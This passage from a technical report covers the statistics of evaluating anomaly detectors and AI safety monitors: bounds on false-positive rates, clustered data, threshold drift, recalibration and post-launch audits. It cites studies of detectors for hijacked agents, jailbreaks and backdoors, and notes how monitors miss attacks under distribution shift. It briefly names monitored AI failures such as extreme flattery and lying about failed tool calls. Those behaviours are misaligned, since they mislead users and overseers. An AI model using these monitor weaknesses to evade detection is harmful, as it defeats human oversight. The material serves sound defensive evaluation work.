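None of these methods guarantees anything about missed anomalies. Hennhöfer and colleagues state that the methods' validity does not depend on the quality of the score, although the number of anomalies found does. A detector that scored inputs at random would still satisfy the quantile rule, but with a false-alarm budget of 5 percent it would catch only 5 percent of anomalies. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, it would usually meet the FDR target by raising no alarms.

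Using a higher rank, a larger p-value or a lower FDR target reduces false alarms but makes misses more common, because each makes the threshold stricter. With 100,000 calibration inputs, the single anomaly among 10,000 inputs can raise an alarm, but it often won't. If the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow bell curves of equal width and the AUROC is 0.99, the anomaly's score would be high enough about one time in six.

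## How many examples a claimed false-positive rate needs

A threshold set for an FPR of 5 percent may give 3 or 7 percent, so an evaluator has to test it on fresh normal inputs and count the false alarms. How precisely this measures the FPR depends mostly on the number of false alarms, and at strict thresholds there are often none.

### No false alarms

Suppose the evaluator fixes a threshold with a true FPR of p and runs n independent normal inputs without a single alarm. The chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The largest p that still gives it a 5 percent chance satisfies

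(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If n normal inputs raise no alarm, the false-positive rate is at most about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. This is called the rule of three, and the 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. A claimed rate of 1 percent therefore needs about 300 normal inputs without a false alarm, and a claimed rate of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) used the rule to warn surgeons about small studies. They looked at reports of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the study, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 operations or 12 in 100.

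Even a good detector can easily fail a test that allows no false alarms. If its true FPR is 1 in 20,000, half the claimed 1 in 10,000, it will still raise at least one false alarm in 30,000 inputs 78 percent of the time. A longer test can allow a few false alarms and support the same claim:

| False alarms allowed | Inputs needed to support 1 in 10,000 | Chance of passing if the true FPR is 1 in 20,000 |
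|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 31% |
| 5 | 105,100 | 57% |
| 10 | 169,600 | 77% |

The evaluator has to choose a row before starting. If the evaluator tests 30,000 inputs but extends the test to 47,400 whenever there is one false alarm, a detector with an FPR of exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 7.6 percent chance of passing instead of 5 percent. In its *Biometrics Requirements* (2024), a certification standard for fingerprint and face readers, the FIDO Alliance expects manufacturers to aim well below the required error rates so that they do not fail by chance.

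### Exact intervals

When there are k false alarms, the Clopper–Pearson interval gives the range of FPRs compatible with that count. At its lower end, k or more false alarms would have a 2.5 percent chance, and at its upper end, k or fewer would. Both ends are percentiles of Beta distributions:

lower end = 2.5th percentile of Beta(k, n − k + 1)

upper end = 97.5th percentile of Beta(k + 1, n − k)

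For k = 0 the lower end is zero and the upper end is about 3.7/n. This is higher than 3/n because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5 percent error on each side. A report therefore has to state which kind of bound it uses.

The image detector AIDE-PROGAN, for example, flagged 7 of 1,000 real faces, so the interval for its FPR is 0.28 to 1.44 percent. At a base rate of 1 percent and its measured TPR of 90.1 percent, its precision could be from 39 to 76 percent.

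The textbook confidence interval, the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly for rare errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that it has zero width when there are no false alarms, as if the rate were known exactly. An ordinary bootstrap, which draws new samples from the test data, has the same problem because every sample also contains zero false alarms.

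Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper–Pearson too cautious and prefer the Wilson interval, an approximation that is usually narrower. But they compared the methods on success rates spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, while a detector's FPR is usually close to zero. When a test produces no false alarms, the one-sided Wilson bound is 2.7/n, and a detector with that FPR would produce no false alarms 6.7 percent of the time, rather than the intended 5 percent. Clopper–Pearson is therefore safer for supporting a claim about a low FPR. The Python library SciPy can compute both.

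### Measuring a rate to within 20 percent

Showing that the FPR is below a limit takes less data than measuring it. The standard deviation of a count of k rare, independent events is about √k, so the relative margin of error at 95 percent confidence is 1.96/√k. For a margin of 20 percent,

k = (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 false alarms

The number of inputs needed to produce that many depends on the FPR:

| FPR | Inputs to support it with no false alarms | Inputs to measure it within 20% |
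|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1,800 |
| 1% | 299 | 9,500 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 96,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 960,000 |

*Biometric Testing Best Practices*, a guide to testing fingerprint and face recognition, gives a looser version called the rule of 30. If a test produces 30 errors, we can be 90 percent confident that the true error rate is within 30 percent of the measured rate. With 11 errors, the margin is 50 percent.

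NIST (2015), the US standards institute, notes that the rule seems to require testing until 30 errors occur, so evaluators cannot know the sample size in advance. They can instead estimate it from the FPR they expect. At 1 percent, 3,000 inputs should give about 30 false alarms.

### Zero false alarms in 825 sessions

Abbasi and colleagues tested a detector for hijacked software agents, a logistic regression on the words and word pairs in each session. It caught 76.3 percent of 831 attacks and flagged none of 825 normal sessions, so its measured precision was 100 percent at any base rate.

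The exact two-sided upper bound on its FPR is 1 − 0.025^(1/825), or 0.45 percent. At a base rate of 2 percent, 1,000 sessions would contain about 15 real alarms and up to 4.4 false ones, a precision of at least 78 percent. Abbasi and colleagues report a slightly lower bound of 77.1 percent, which matches the result when the lower end of the TPR's interval is used as well. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, the same FPR bound would give a lower bound on precision of only 15 percent. Raising the lower bound on precision to 95 percent at the 2 percent base rate would take about 4,500 normal sessions without a false alarm.

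The bound also depends on the mix of normal sessions. Only 225 of the 825 normal sessions were hard negatives, and the upper bound on the FPR for those alone is 1.6 percent. If all normal traffic resembled them, the guaranteed precision at a 2 percent base rate would fall to 49 percent.

However, an expected FPR is more useful than an upper bound for planning how many reviewers to hire. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several upper bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5 percent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* also argues that upper bounds can mislead when used in later calculations, and recommends using the full range of plausible rates, weighted by a prior. With a prior that treats all FPRs as equally likely, the expected FPR after 0 false alarms in 825 is 1/827, or 0.12 percent, which gives a precision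 of 93 percent at the 2 percent base rate. Another common prior, Beta(½, ½), gives 96 percent. Because these estimates depend on the prior, a safety claim should rest on the bound.

Even a large sample doesn't show how the detector will perform on other kinds of session. When Abbasi and colleagues ran a version of this detector on AgentDojo at its original threshold, it again raised no false alarms, but it also missed all 2,294 hijacked sessions. Zero false alarms is a good result only if the detector also catches anomalies at the same threshold.

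### A TPR measured on 50 anomalies

Anomalies are usually harder to collect than normal inputs, so the TPR often rests on a small sample. Suppose the test has 50 anomalies, the base rate is 0.1 percent and, to isolate the effect, the evaluator knows that the FPR is exactly 0.1 percent. The exact interval for the TPR then gives an interval for precision through Bayes' rule:

| Anomalies caught | TPR | 95% interval for TPR | Precision | Interval for precision |
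|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 78–97% | 47% | 44–49% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 66–90% | 44% | 40–47% |
| 25 of 50 | 50% | 36–64% | 33% | 26–39% |
| 5 of 50 | 10% | 3–22% | 9% | 3–18% |

Fifty anomalies are enough for a fairly good estimate of precision when the detector catches most of them. At a strict threshold that catches only a few, the largest plausible TPR is more than six times the smallest, and precision is almost as uncertain. The number of missed attacks is uncertain in every row. A detector that catches 40 of 50 anomalies may miss anywhere from 10 to 34 percent of similar ones. For a TPR near 50 percent, a margin of error of 10 percentage points requires about 96 anomalies, and a margin of 5 points requires about 384.

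In practice the FPR is uncertain too. For reasonably large counts, the relative errors of the two rates combine as

relative error of TPR/FPR ≈ √[ (1 − TPR)/(anomalies caught) + (1 − FPR)/(false alarms) ]

Suppose the detector catches 40 of 50 anomalies and flags 100 of 10,000 normal inputs. The formula gives a relative standard error of √(0.2/40 + 0.99/100), or about 12 percent. The 95 percent interval for the ratio of real to false alarms therefore extends a factor of about 1.27 above and below the measured value. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, precision is 7.4 percent, with an interval from 5.9 to 9.2 percent. The false alarms contribute about twice as much to the squared error as the anomalies, so collecting more normal inputs would reduce the error more than collecting more anomalies.

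### Inputs from the same user, session or template

All these calculations assume independent inputs. If one user writes in an unusual dialect, a detector may flag most of that user's messages, and a hundred such messages carry little more information than one. The same applies to prompts built from one template, or to a model's repeated answers to the same question. *Biometric Testing Best Practices* warns that ten samples from each of 100 people are not equivalent to one sample from each of 1,000.

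The usual measure of the loss is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, gives as

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the average number of inputs per cluster, such as a user, and ρ is the correlation between two inputs from the same cluster. Suppose 30,000 normal inputs come from 300 users, with 100 inputs each and ρ = 0.1. The design effect is 10.9, so the test gives about as much information as 2,750 independent inputs. If there were no false alarms, the upper bound on the false-positive rate would be roughly 1 in 900 instead of 1 in 10,000.

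But a test without false alarms gives no estimate of ρ, so a cautious evaluator can treat each user as one observation. Since none of the 300 users triggered a false alarm, at most about 1 percent of users would trigger one in 100 inputs. If all users contribute the same number of inputs, the FPR per input cannot exceed this 1 percent either.

When there are false alarms, resampling whole clusters gives a more realistic interval:

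1. Draw 300 users at random from the 300 in the test, allowing repeats.
2. Take all the inputs of each user drawn and calculate the FPR.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

Suppose the 30,000 inputs produce 300 false alarms, an FPR of 1 percent. If the inputs were independent, the interval would run from 0.89 to 1.12 percent. But if all the false alarms come from six users with 50 each, resampling users gives a wider interval, from 0.33 to 1.83 percent, because those six users may be drawn only twice in total in one resample and 11 times in another.

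Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the standard error that also accounts for clusters. For a false-positive rate it is essentially

standard error = (1/n) × √[ sum over clusters of (false alarms in the cluster − FPR × inputs in the cluster)² ]

In the example this is 0.40 percentage points, seven times the standard error for independent inputs. Miller compared the two calculations on real tests of language models. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which translates each question into many languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10, so the size of the correction has to be estimated from the data.

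Neither method works well with few clusters. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 and notes that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests meant to have a 5 percent error rate actually have a rate of 8 to 12 percent. The number of clusters with false alarms also matters. In the example, only six users have false alarms, and an exact interval for the share of such users would put the upper limit on the FPR at about 2.2 percent, above the 1.83 percent from resampling.

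Evaluators therefore have to report the number of clusters and choose the right unit to resample. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples questions with all their paraphrases, and *evalci* (2026), a Python library, offers the same method for any grouping. Abbasi and colleagues grouped AgentDojo sessions by task and resampled the 117 groups. Their interval for the precision of AlignmentCheck with Claude was wide partly because it was based on only about 15 false alarms.

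### Reweighting the test set

Discarding anomalies to lower a test set's base rate gives about the same result on average as reweighting, but any single estimate is much less certain. With 825 normal sessions and a target base rate of 2 percent, the evaluator would keep only 17 of the 831 attacks. For a detector with a TPR of 77 percent, the standard error of the TPR would rise from 1.5 to 10 percentage points.

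Reweighting uses all 831 attacks, whereas an earlier version of the study by Abbasi and colleagues discarded some of them. At a 2 percent base rate, the 95 percent interval for one detector's average precision was 2.46 times as wide with discarding as with reweighting. An interval's width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so discarding attacks widened the interval about as much as losing five sixths of the data would.

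Reweighting does not make up for a shortage of normal inputs, though. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, one false alarm would have cut the estimated precision of the detector with no false alarms in 825 sessions from 100 to 39 percent, and a second would have cut it to 24 percent. Abbasi and colleagues mostly report base rates of 1 percent or more because of the size of their test set. An evaluator interested in rarer anomalies can keep every anomaly already collected, but needs many more normal inputs.

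## Whether the threshold holds on live traffic

The quantile rule holds only while normal live inputs are exchangeable with the calibration data. Live traffic may break this condition by including languages, topics or tools that the calibration data lacks.

### Why harmless novelty raises a distance

The Mahalanobis detector adds up deviations in thousands of directions, so a small change in all of them changes the total a lot. Suppose a model has 4,096 activations and normal inputs give them a Gaussian distribution. The squared distance then averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 90, and the threshold for an FPR of 5 percent is near 4,245. If live inputs raise the variance of every activation by 2 percent, the FPR rises to 23 percent, and if they raise it by 5 percent, the FPR rises to 72 percent. Real distances vary more between inputs than the Gaussian assumption implies (Feng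 and colleagues' typical values ran from 50 to 100), so the real increase should be smaller, but the FPR would still rise.

*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) measured a drift of this kind in 96 combinations of network, normal data and anomalies. The detector rescaled the activations and scored each input by its distance from normal examples. A threshold set for an FPR of 10 percent on the networks' training data produced an FPR of 19.4 percent on test data. Correcting for the change in the mean did not help, but correcting both the mean and the variance of each direction closed about three quarters of the gap.

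A large shift in a single direction can also put an input above the threshold. Suppose one activation depends on the language of the input, and its standard deviation in the reference set is small (0.1) only because all the reference inputs are in English. A Swahili input moves it by 5, or 50 standard deviations, which adds 2,500 to the squared distance. An otherwise ordinary Swahili input then scores about 6,600, far above the threshold.

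An operator can't simply drop the harmless directions, because which directions matter depends on the anomalies. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tested this on four image classifiers. Keeping only the directions that best separated a given set of anomalies raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But on one classifier, keeping the best directions for one anomaly set made the detector worse on others.

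### Thresholds from curated prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues tested whether thresholds for jailbreak detectors carry over to real users. They took 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and set each threshold for an FPR of 5 percent. Then they measured the FPR on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which contains real users' messages to a chatbot:

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
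|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

GradSafe compares the gradients a prompt produces in the model with the gradients from known safe and unsafe prompts. On Llama-2, MTK's false positive rate on fresh Dolly prompts stayed close to 5 percent, so a test on Dolly alone would not have revealed the problem.

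A threshold set on only 200 prompts can miss its target by chance, but Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance would rarely push the measured FPR above about 9 percent. Sixteen of the 20 FPRs in the table are higher than that. When the researchers calibrated MTK on ToxicChat samples as small as the Dolly set, the FPR was lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the source of the calibration prompts mattered more than their number.

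Part of the cause is that MTK and the linear probe also use Dolly prompts as reference data. The calibration prompts were different prompts from the same collection, so they got low scores, which made the threshold too low. This can't be the whole explanation, because windowed perplexity has no reference prompts and still had FPRs of 12 to 17 percent.

Results were similar on WildChat, a second collection of real users' prompts. Thresholds set on Dolly flagged more than 5 percent of WildChat prompts in 19 of 20 cases, and removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference. Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat, though not exactly. An operator with no traffic of their own would therefore do better to calibrate on prompts from another service's real users than on curated instructions.

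Recalibrating on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts brought MTK's FPR to between 3.2 and 5.4 percent. It also lowered the average TPR over the twelve attack families, from 96.5 to 57.0 percent on Llama-2 and from 93.3 to 74.2 percent on Llama-3. The high detection rates had depended on a threshold that flagged far too many harmless prompts. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, the TPR of 96.5 percent and the intended FPR of 5 percent would give a precision of 1.9 percent on Llama-2. The actual precision on ToxicChat would be 0.4 percent, and recalibration raises it to only 1.0 percent.

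The passage of time can have the same effect as a change of source. *CyberCane* (2026) calibrated phishing detectors to an FPR of 1 percent on older e-mail collections and ran them on messages collected in 2025. Three ordinary trained detectors flagged 20 to 23 percent of the legitimate messages. Even a threshold that allowed no false alarms on the validation data gave an FPR of at least 8.9 percent on the 2025 messages. When the calibration and test messages came from the same collection, all the methods stayed near their target FPR.

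A shift in traffic can also change the threshold a detector needs without harming its ranking of inputs. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. Its score measures agreement during text generation, and low agreement is suspicious. Clean inputs averaged 0.68 on news summaries and 0.83 on mathematics problems, while inputs with a trigger scored far lower than clean ones on every kind of text tested. The same score could therefore be used for each kind of text, but the threshold had to be set on representative traffic.

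### Replacing part of the reference set

Changing the reference data is a bigger step than moving the threshold, because it can change which attacks the detector recognises. MTK compares each prompt with 800 harmless and 800 malicious examples. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew these examples at random and kept everything else fixed, the TPR for the SAA family on Mistral ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

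They then made a controlled change. In one version they replaced 200 of the malicious examples with others from the same source, and in another they replaced them with examples resembling SAA attacks, none of which appeared in the test. They refitted the detector and reset the threshold for an FPR of 5 percent each time. Each cell gives the TPR for SAA, followed by the average TPR for the other eleven families:

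| Reference set | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0% / 61.0% | 0.2% / 78.5% | 43.8% / 47.2% | 1.1% / 56.3% |
| 200 ordinary replacements | 0.0% / 55.5% | 0.2% / 78.9% | 35.7% / 41.7% | 0.9% / 55.9% |
| 200 SAA-like replacements | 70.6% / 56.4% | 100% / 72.7% | 32.4% / 9.5% | 100% / 49.2% |

On Llama-3, the SAA-like examples took the detector from missing nearly every SAA prompt to catching all of them. The ordinary replacements had no such effect, so the improvement came from the content of the new examples. However, the average for the other families fell by about 6 points. On Mistral, the same change reduced SAA detection, and the detector lost most of its coverage of everything else.

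Averaged equally over all twelve families, TPR rose by only 1 to 3 points on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, and fell from 47 to 11 percent on Mistral. Whether such a change is worth making depends on which attacks the operator expects. After any change to the reference set, the operator has to retest every family, including those the change was not meant to affect.

MTK's release comes with one fixed random seed per model, which determines the reference set. Tehabsim and colleagues report, without suggesting a reason, that compared with about 50 other seeds, the released one had the highest average AUROC on three models and the second highest on Llama-2. A published result from one reference set may therefore be close to the best case, and an average over several draws is a safer prediction.

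### Twenty Swahili examples

MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), the benchmark by Feng and colleagues, tests monitors on failures that their training data did not cover. The researchers trained a guard model, which is a classifier that labels conversations safe or unsafe, on a deliberately narrow dataset. They tested it on seven kinds of unsafe conversation absent from that dataset, such as extreme flattery and lies about failed software calls. They also combined it with OOD detectors and measured how many harmless Swahili conversations each combination flagged. Every threshold gave an FPR of 1 percent on ordinary safe conversations:

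| Monitor | Unsafe conversations caught, average | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With Mahalanobis distance and 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

Adding Mahalanobis distance increased the detection rate for unsafe conversations by 6 percentage points, and the 20 Swahili examples removed most of the false alarms without reducing that gain.

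So few examples can help because they change the covariance matrix. In the earlier illustration, a Swahili input lay 50 standard deviations from the mean in one direction. If 20 of 1,000 reference inputs are in Swahili, the standard deviation in that direction rises from 0.1 to about 0.7. The direction then adds about 48 to the squared distance instead of 2,500, and an ordinary Swahili input falls below the threshold. In general, when a share p of the reference inputs has some property, that property alone can add at most about (1 − p)/p to the squared distance. The same 20 examples would therefore reduce the distance less in a much larger reference set.

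The MOOD result is encouraging but incomplete evidence that repair works. The remaining 7.6 percent is far above the 1 percent budget. All the Swahili conversations were machine translations from one dataset, so 20 of them probably represent the rest better than 20 messages from real speakers would represent live Swahili traffic. None of the seven unsafe sets consists of Swahili conversations, so the unchanged 44.8 percent doesn't measure whether the repaired monitor became worse at catching unsafe conversations in Swahili, which no longer stand out by their language.

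The repair also required someone to know that Swahili was missing. If Swahili makes up 1 percent of normal traffic, the repair lowers the overall FPR from about 2.0 percent to 1.1 percent. If another 5 percent of normal traffic is of unfamiliar kinds that nobody has listed, and the monitor flags them as often as it flagged Swahili before the repair, the overall FPR is still about 6 percent afterward. A test set built from known categories can't reveal these extra false alarms, but reviewers may notice after launch that many false alarms share a language or topic.

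### Unfamiliar tools

Another kind of novelty arises when owners give software agents new tools. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by hiding tool names from their detectors of hijacked agents while keeping the threshold fixed. With all names visible, the FPR was 19.2 percent for the logistic regression and 4.5 percent for the recurrent network. With all names hidden, it rose to 65.7 and 73.7 percent, respectively.

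Most of this came from inputs that had no counterpart in training. The logistic regression counts how often an agent uses each known tool, so every count is zero in a session with only new tools. Few training sessions looked like that, and the model's weights turned the zeros into a constant shift towards "attack". The recurrent network represents every new tool by one "unknown" symbol, which never appeared in its training data. Replacing a random fifth of the tool names with that symbol during training fixed the problem in this test, keeping the FPR between 5.3 and 7.0 percent.

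Thresholds failed even without such gaps. Another detector used a general-purpose language model to turn the text of each step into a list of numbers, so it still received input when a tool name was new. Its FPR was 0.1 percent in the original test but rose to between 4.6 and 10.6 percent on three domains held out of training (medicine, coding and the web). On the other two held-out domains, its TPR fell instead, to 34.5 percent for banking and 62.0 percent for e-mail. Operators would soon notice the extra false alarms, but they would find the missed attacks only if they looked for them.

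Abbasi and colleagues also tried adjusting the threshold without labels, using 200 sessions from each new domain to match the alarm rate in the original test. The logistic regression's FPR had been between 50 and 72 percent in the individual domains, and the adjustment lowered its average to between 22 and 31 percent. Matching the alarm rate controls the reviewers' workload, but it doesn't move attacks back to the top of the ranking. With attacks at 2 percent of sessions, the recurrent network still caught only 12 to 27 percent of them.

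### Drift or contamination

A more basic problem with recalibrating on unlabelled traffic is that a rise in the number of inputs scoring above the threshold can have different causes. Normal inputs may have changed, in which case the threshold should rise, or more anomalies may have arrived, in which case it should stay where it is. Balachandran proved that scores alone cannot always distinguish the two.

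The proof compares two situations. In both, a share α of the original normal inputs scored above the old threshold. In the drift case there are no anomalies, but normal inputs now score above the threshold more often. In the contamination case normal inputs have not changed, but a share π of the traffic consists of anomalies whose scores have the same distribution as the top α of normal scores. The amount of drift is chosen so that the share of inputs above the old threshold is the same in both cases:

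share above the old threshold = π + α(1 − π)

The rest of the score distribution is identical too, so any method that uses only unlabelled scores must choose its new threshold in the same way in both cases. In the drift case, keeping the FPR at α means flagging only a fraction of the inputs above the old threshold. In the contamination case, the anomalies are spread through that group like everything else in it, so the detector catches at most the same fraction of them:

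highest possible TPR = α / [π + α(1 − π)]

A threshold set with labels would catch all of these anomalies. For α = 10 percent and π = 5 percent, the limit without labels is 69 percent. Other values follow from the formula:

| FPR limit (α) | 5% anomalies | 1% anomalies | 0.1% anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |

The limit depends mostly on the ratio of π to α. Rare anomalies do little harm at a loose threshold, because they hardly change the alarm rate. But useful precision on rare anomalies requires an FPR near or below the base rate, where the limit is about half or lower.

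This is a worst case. Anomalies that score far above any plausible normal input are easier to separate, but the operator then has to assume how high normal scores can go, and unlabelled data cannot confirm that assumption. Balachandran also built a recalibration method that needs no labels and limits the FPR by using a cautious estimate of the share of anomalies. With a target FPR of 10 percent, the method stayed below the target in all 1,695 tests with material drift, averaging 4.2 percent, but its median TPR was only about two thirds of what a correctly calibrated threshold would have achieved.

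Detectors that update their own reference data can do much worse. Some keep a store of suspected anomalies and add the most suspicious inputs from every batch, even if the batch contains only normal inputs. Those normal inputs then raise the scores of similar inputs, which makes further mistakes more likely. When anomalies arrived in bursts and made up at most 10 percent of inputs in Balachandran's tests, normal inputs came to fill more than 90 percent of the store, and the average AUROC fell by 0.163. Judging new entries only against a fixed set of normal inputs, not the store, prevented this.

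### Monitoring after launch

An operator therefore needs some labels from live traffic and has to get the most from a limited number of checks. The operator can track the alarm rate without any labels. Suppose a system handles 100,000 inputs a day, and its threshold has an FPR of 0.1 percent. It should raise about 100 false alarms a day, and if the inputs are independent, the count should nearly always be between 70 and 130. A count outside that range, or a sudden drop, is reason to investigate.

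Real counts vary more than this because inputs from one user or event often arrive together. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) describes tests that look for groups of accounts trying to copy a model. Thresholds set on early weeks were meant to raise an alarm in 1 percent of normal weeks, but they raised one in 12 percent of later normal weeks. Resampling individual accounts did not help, because it broke up the groups and trends that cause the variation. Resampling whole weeks, each compared with an earlier period, worked better. The limits on an alarm count should likewise be based on how much the count has varied between past days or weeks.

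Another option is to watch the whole distribution of scores. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compared the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample and measured the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. In 86.8 percent of 800 runs, the method raised an alarm after a sudden change in the inputs and raised none on a matching stream without a change. With a window of 100, it took about 40 inputs on average to detect the change. But the change was from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, which is far more drastic than a few extra anomalies. The method's false-alarm rate was also 5.4 times as high on varied traffic, unless Leong recalibrated it on similar traffic.

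Such a test can easily miss changes at a strict threshold. If the FPR rises from 0.1 to 0.5 percent and the other scores stay the same, the cumulative distribution moves by only 0.4 percentage points, but daily false alarms in the example rise from 100 to 500.

Neither signal explains why scores have changed, so people also have to check random samples of flagged and unflagged inputs. Let q be the alarm rate, P the share of checked alarms that are real, and m the share of checked unflagged inputs that turn out to be anomalies. Then

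FPR = q(1 − P) / (1 − π)

TPR = qP / [qP + (1 − q)m]

When anomalies are rare, 1 − π is almost 1, so the FPR is close to q(1 − P). In the earlier example, a detector with a TPR of 80 percent and an FPR of 1 percent runs on a million inputs, 1,000 of them anomalies. If 37 of 500 checked alarms are real, the estimated FPR is 1.0 percent, and the uncertainty in P gives a range of only 0.97 to 1.02 percent. A modest audit of the alarms is therefore enough to measure the realized FPR precisely.

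The TPR is much harder to measure. The detector misses 200 anomalies among 989,210 unflagged inputs, so an audit of 1,000 unflagged inputs has an 82 percent chance of finding no misses. If it finds none, there could still be almost 3,000 missed anomalies by the rule of three, and the TPR could be as low as 21 percent. Finding about ten misses would take 50,000 checks.

Checking more of the inputs just below the threshold helps estimate the number of misses. Suppose 150 of the 200 misses are among the top 5 percent of unflagged scores. A thousand checks there would find about three, and each would count as 49 misses because reviewers checked one in 49 of those inputs. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine this kind of weighting with separate samples from different groups of inputs. When they estimated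 the error rate of a digit classifier that was wrong about 1 percent of the time, 100 checks were as informative as about 900 random ones. The gain was smaller on other datasets, and on one of them weighting by score without the groups did slightly worse than random sampling. Reviewers also have to check some low-scoring inputs, because a detector can rank a whole family of anomalies as more normal than ordinary traffic.

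*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) uses such an audit to update the detector automatically. People label every flagged input and a random 20 percent of the others, and each anomaly found among the others counts five times. The system then chooses a threshold and periodically retrains the score to keep the share of missed anomalies below 5 percent. Yamada et al. call this share the FPR because they count normal inputs as positive. An earlier method, *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024), adjusts only the threshold.

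Both methods suit settings where missing an anomaly is much worse than raising a false alarm, but they would require a lot of labeling when anomalies are rare. Yamada and colleagues' system flags every input for a person to label until it has found enough anomalies. In their main experiments, 20 percent of inputs were anomalies. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, this phase would last about 200 times as long.

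For most operators it is more practical to recalibrate on recent normal inputs that people have checked. Two shortcuts go wrong:

- **Setting the threshold so that 1 percent of all traffic raises an alarm.** If anomalies grow to 2 percent of traffic and score above every normal input, the detector misses half of them.
- **Recalibrating only on inputs that raised no alarm.** This removes the highest-scoring normal inputs each time, so the threshold keeps falling. Even without any drift, an FPR of 1 percent becomes 2 percent after one round and about 12 percent after twelve.

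The calibration sample therefore has to include normal inputs that raised false alarms and exclude confirmed anomalies. Reviewers need to check only the highest-scoring inputs, because these determine a strict threshold. For an FPR of 0.1 percent, the operator can draw 10,100 recent inputs at random, which leaves at least 10,000 normal ones if no more than 100 are anomalies. Reviewers work down from the highest score, discarding anomalies, until they have found ten normal inputs, and use the tenth one's score as the threshold. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, the sample contains about ten anomalies, so they may need to check only about 20 inputs.

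Retraining the detector also requires recalibration, even if the traffic has not changed, because the new version gives different scores. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, converts each version's scores to a scale where a given value always means the same FPR. In one test, the actual FPR was within 2.3 percent (relative) of the intended FPR for rates from 10 down to 0.1 percent, and within 7.2 percent at 0.01 percent. The conversion works while normal traffic stays fairly stable. If normal traffic changes, the conversion needs fresh data too, and the audit of alarms will show whether the new threshold meets its target on inputs not used to set it.

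## What a safety report on a detector should state

Someone deciding whether to rely on a detector usually has only the published figures, without the underlying scores or traffic. A useful report lets that reader use their own base rate to estimate how many alarms to expect and how many will be real.

### What published evaluations leave out

Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations that test detectors on records of software agents' actions. None of the evaluations varied the share of attacks. Four reported a measure that does not depend on a threshold, such as AUROC. Most of the others reported results at a single operating point, and one gave only a qualitative description. Six had no test on data from a second source, and only one tested its detector against attackers who adapt to it. Abbasi and colleagues did not search systematically, so they may have missed better evaluations.

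Fixing the share of attacks in a test set does little harm if readers can correct for it. Several of the audited studies report precision and recall but no FPR, which readers can calculate using Bayes' rule and the test set's base rate. If half of the test inputs are attacks and precision and recall are both 90 percent, the FPR is 10 percent. With the same recall and FPR, precision would be about 8 percent at a base rate of 1 percent. An F1 score alone is not enough to calculate the FPR, since an F1 of 0.90 on the same balanced test set fits any FPR from 0 to 22 percent. One of the audited studies also tested its detector on outside data that contained only anomalies, so no FPR can be calculated from that test.

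### Three sets of recommendations

Abbasi and colleagues end with seven recommendations, which in brief are:

1. Report AUROC together with average precision and precision at a fixed threshold, for stated base rates such as 1 to 10 percent, with intervals.
2. Describe the normal inputs, and give the FPR for each kind of normal input and the TPR for each kind of attack.
3. State what share of the agents' tool calls in the test used tools that the detector had seen in training, and include a test with many new tools.
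4. Fix thresholds without using test data, and report how they perform on every test set.
5. Include a simple detector that reads only the text, and test what happens when an attacker changes a cue the detector relies on.
6. When a detector fails on a second benchmark, train the same kind of detector on that benchmark to see whether it could have succeeded.
7. Test released monitors in the same way, with the decision rule that comes with them.

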